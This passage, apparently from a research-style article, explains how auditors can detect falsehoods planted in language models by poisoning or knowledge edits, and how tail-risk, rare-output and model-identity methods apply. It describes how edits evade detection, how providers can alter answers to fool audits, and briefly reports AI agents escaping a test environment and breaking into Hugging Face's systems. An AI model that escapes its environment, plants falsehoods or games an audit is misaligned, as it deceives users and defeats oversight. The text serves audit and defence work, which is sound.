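Here the methods are independent within each type, but together they miss 36% of falsehoods. An attacker who knows this will use an edit, because edits escape both methods 72% of the time.

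It helps to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Two kinds of model diffing may both miss a falsehood that the attacker has diluted with ordinary web pages, while a direct question about the fact would still reveal it. Auditors can check this by running diffing and direct questions on the same test models and counting how many falsehoods at least one method finds. If that is 16 out of 20, the lower bound on their combined power is 60%, without assuming that the methods fail independently.

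### How much a clean set of questions can prove

Kaur asks the same thing about safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of harmful requests. The paper compares a model that gives harmful answers at rate p with a model that does so half as often. If all n answers are harmless, the odds of having the worse model are multiplied by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 requests. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on it divides the odds by about 14, which is strong evidence. At 1 in 1,000, it divides them by only 1.3. If an audit can run at most 100,000 requests, a clean run cannot halve the odds when the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The eight test suites that Kaur examined have at most 2,100 items, so clean runs on them can support claims about common harms but not about very rare ones.

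Planted falsehoods are a slightly easier case because a clean model contains none, so the comparison is with a rate of zero instead of p/2. The multiplier on the odds becomes (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that n blindly sampled questions all miss. Halving the odds takes half as many questions. But at a hit rate of one in a million, 100,000 questions have only a 9.5% chance of detecting a falsehood if any were planted, and finding nothing lowers a 10% prior only to 9.1%.

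Kaur points out that a more sensitive scoring rule can raise the rate without extra questions. For example, an auditor with grey-box access could count a false answer as a hit whenever it is a strong runner-up.

The result also applies only to the kind of questions asked. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot requests and found that the benchmark requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. Finding no planted falsehoods with one kind of question puts no limit on how often the model states them in response to another kind, unless there is some reason to think it behaves similarly on both.

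### Forecasting the worst answer from a sample

Some researchers try to get more out of a limited set of questions by measuring how close each answer came to being bad. A model might give dangerous instructions in one out of 10,000 attempts at the same question. One attempt would almost certainly look safe, but the token probabilities can reveal the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the question's elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

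ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then look at how quickly questions become rarer as the score rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of questions that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of S often follows a straight line, called a Gumbel tail:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the score that one question in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

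Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one question in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then adds 0.5 to the top score. The forecast for one question in 100,000 is −1.0, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 6.6%. For one in a million, it is −0.5, or 19%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

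*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be much too low if the sample lacks a rare kind of question that users will ask. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Their remedy is to finetune the model until forecasts of its worst behaviour become accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in one test. A developer can do this for known kinds of rare input, but it doesn't help an outside auditor looking for an unknown kind.

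Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured elicitation probabilities using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model would take. They steered a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, and a paraphrase raised it to 19%. An auditor who has measured the probability precisely for one wording may therefore know little about the probability for another.

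### Estimating the chance of a rare output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches to a slightly different problem, estimating how often a randomly generated input makes the model output a particular token.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that produces t more often, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, the estimate is the average of

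(p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if the model outputs t, otherwise 0)

Suppose the inputs producing t make up one in a million under p and one in ten under q. If the ratio of p to q is the same for all of these inputs, each hit has a weight of 0.00001. With 100 hits in 1,000 samples, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton build q using gradients, which show how replacing each input token would change the logit of t.

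*Activation extrapolation* estimates how likely a random input is to make the model produce t, without having to find an input that does. The main version records the model's final activation for n random inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part to get n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce t.

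The researchers tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on small models with one, two and four layers. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the target tokens' true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

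In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same small models without first using the known answers to correct the estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method moves towards the target in stages, starting each new search from the activations that came closest in the last one. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

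*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of stages to models that show only their answers. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level of severity, a tenth of those reach the second, a tenth of those reach the third, and 40% of those reach the target, the overall probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model writes far too much. But the estimate applies only to the paper's artificial prompts, which are generated by picking tokens close to random points in another model's embedding space.

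### Can these methods detect one altered fact?

A forecast from sampled questions almost certainly can't reveal a planted falsehood if the altered fact is isolated. Suppose someone edits a model so that it gives a false answer 95% of the time about one fact in a list of a million. An auditor samples 1,000 of the facts at random and makes a Gumbel-tail forecast. There is a 99.9% chance that the sample doesn't include the edited fact. If the edit left everything else unchanged, the auditor then gets the same scores, line and forecast as for a clean model. In the made-up example above, the line predicted 19% for the worst question in a million, and the auditor couldn't tell from the sample that the true figure is 95%. In the other 0.1% of cases, the auditor has already asked about the edited fact and doesn't need a forecast.

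Ordinary mistakes cause a second problem. If the score is the probability of a wrong answer, and the model is wrong about 10% of the facts, the ten highest scores will nearly always belong to ordinary mistakes. The forecast is then only that the model will make more mistakes, which the auditor already knew.

Importance sampling needs a target, such as the answer "450". Even with the right target, the search relies on some inputs coming closer to producing it than others. A ROME edit leaves other subjects almost untouched, so nearby questions give the search little guidance. The staged methods also need inputs that get gradually closer to the target, but a carefully edited model answers even nearby questions truthfully and gives a false answer only to the one question affected by the edit.

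Activation extrapolation doesn't have to find the question, but it can still miss a planted falsehood. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the hash function SHA-256. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate that output's probability. This works because the outputs follow a general pattern. A planted falsehood is an exception to the pattern, so if none of the sampled activations contains it, recombining them won't produce it.

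These methods are better suited to a falsehood that affects many questions but rarely appears in the answers. Suppose SDF has affected 10,000 of the million questions, but each gives the false answer only 1% of the time. Asking 1,000 random questions once each has a 9.5% chance of detecting the falsehood. But about ten of those questions would be among the affected ones, and an auditor who compared their token probabilities with a reference model's might notice that the same unusual answer had become more likely for several of them. The methods can also help an auditor who has already found a falsehood estimate how often users will see it.

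### Trading access for questions and computing power

The strength of a clean result also depends on what the developer let the auditor see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these resources can replace another. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they got and how much of the model they could access.

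- For estimating a fairness gap between two groups in small classifiers, more queries and larger networks helped most. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- For detecting whether a developer had swapped a classifier's real answer for its answer to a different input, access was decisive. With only the yes-or-no answers, the networks did no better than guessing, however many queries they had.
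- For detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer, the one closest to the output. With 100 transcripts and that layer, the score was 0.92, slightly better than 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both, it was 0.98.

Each score in the last test is the probability that the network rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on other kinds, and more data often lowered the score on other kinds. This drop is a good reason to measure detection power on several kinds of planted falsehood.

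None of the three tasks involved searching for a planted falsehood. A model that believes a falsehood isn't lying when it repeats it, so a lie detector might well not flag the model. The fairness result is also a poor guide, because a single altered fact barely changes a fairness gap. The swapped answers are probably the closest comparison, and there extra queries didn't help until the auditor could see more than the final answer.

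Auditors sometimes lack even basic access. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. A statement of findings should list restrictions like these.

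### Whether users get the model that the auditor tested

A clean result is worth little to users if the provider serves them a different model. For a model that people download, the auditor can publish the hash of the audited file so that users can check their copy. Users of a hosted model see only its answers, and resellers can save money by substituting a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues, whose IRIS method looks for such substitutions, cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed a check of the model's identity.

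In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) identify a model by obscure facts it barely knows. They collect questions that the official service answers the same way every time, whether rightly or wrongly, and measure how often it later departs from those answers. A suspect service fails if it departs from them significantly more often than the official one does. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a test with 16 commercial models and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. It also flagged 7 of 28 services on six reselling platforms. Once the questions are ready, checking even GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

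A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and found differences in 14, which they attribute to the providers' hardware and software and to rounding of the weights.

A match also doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. These methods are built to detect a different model, and a copy of the audited model with one edited fact would pass because it would agree with the original on nearly every question. Someone could plant a falsehood after the audit without failing the identity check. To rule this out, the auditor needs to confirm that the weights in use have the same hash as the audited ones, either by inspection or with secure hardware that reports what it is running.

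### Whether the provider can adapt its answers

A provider that recognises an auditor's questions can answer them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from outside AI auditing that involved Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The library then looked cleaner than the advertising that people saw.

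Very few changes may be enough. Godinot and colleagues calculate that, in a fairness audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The auditor can include k questions whose genuine answers are already known. If the provider changes m of the n answers, and each known question has a chance q of going unrecognised, at least one change comes to light with probability

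1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

With two changes among 400 answers, 20 known questions and q = 1, that is only 9.5%.

One solution is to hide the audit inside a much larger set of questions. The provider has to answer the whole set and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a secret selection of them through private information retrieval, a form of encryption that prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor read. To hide unfairness, the provider has to change many more answers, which makes the changes easier to detect.

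This protects much less against a provider that planted a falsehood itself. Such a provider knows which answers are false, so it can correct them throughout the larger set without needing to know which ones the auditor will read. The auditor's known questions would expose the corrections only if some of those questions were about the planted falsehood.

It is safer to run the audit on a copy of the weights, on computers the provider doesn't control. If that isn't possible, the auditor can send the questions from ordinary user accounts, at a normal pace and mixed with other requests. These precautions are unnecessary if the suspected attacker is an outsider who poisoned the training data, because the provider then has no reason to hide the result.

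### A model statement of findings

Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the exact number of trials, what counts as one trial, the success rates on unsafe and safe models, and the strongest claim that the result supports. The following statement adapts the template to planted falsehoods, using invented details.

> From 2 to 20 November 2026, we audited version 4.1 of the model on our own computers, with access to its weights (hash attached) and the previous version as a reference model. We tested all 4,000 facts on a published list about prescription medicines, using three direct questions and one practical task for each. We also compared the two versions' token probabilities on 1,000 pages of drug information and followed up every subject this suggested. We found no planted falsehood. We found 212 other false answers, of which the previous version also gives 205, and we traced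 the other seven to an outdated drug label in the training data. To measure our detection power, a separate team planted one false fact from the list in each of 20 copies of the model, ten with synthetic documents and ten with knowledge edits, and reinforced a true fact in the same ways in another 20. We audited all 40 without knowing which were which. We found all ten falsehoods planted with documents and eight of the ten planted by editing, and raised no false alarms. With 95% confidence, our detection power is at least 72% for falsehoods like these, and at least 49% for edits alone. Based on these lower bounds, a reader who put the chance of such a falsehood at 10% before the audit should now put it at about 3%, or about 5% if the only concern is an edit. The result does not cover facts outside the list, events after the model's knowledge cutoff, falsehoods that appear only after a secret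 trigger, or changes made after 20 November. On 21 November, we sent 300 identity-check questions to the public service from ordinary accounts, and the answers were consistent with the audited model, but that check would not reveal a change to a single fact.
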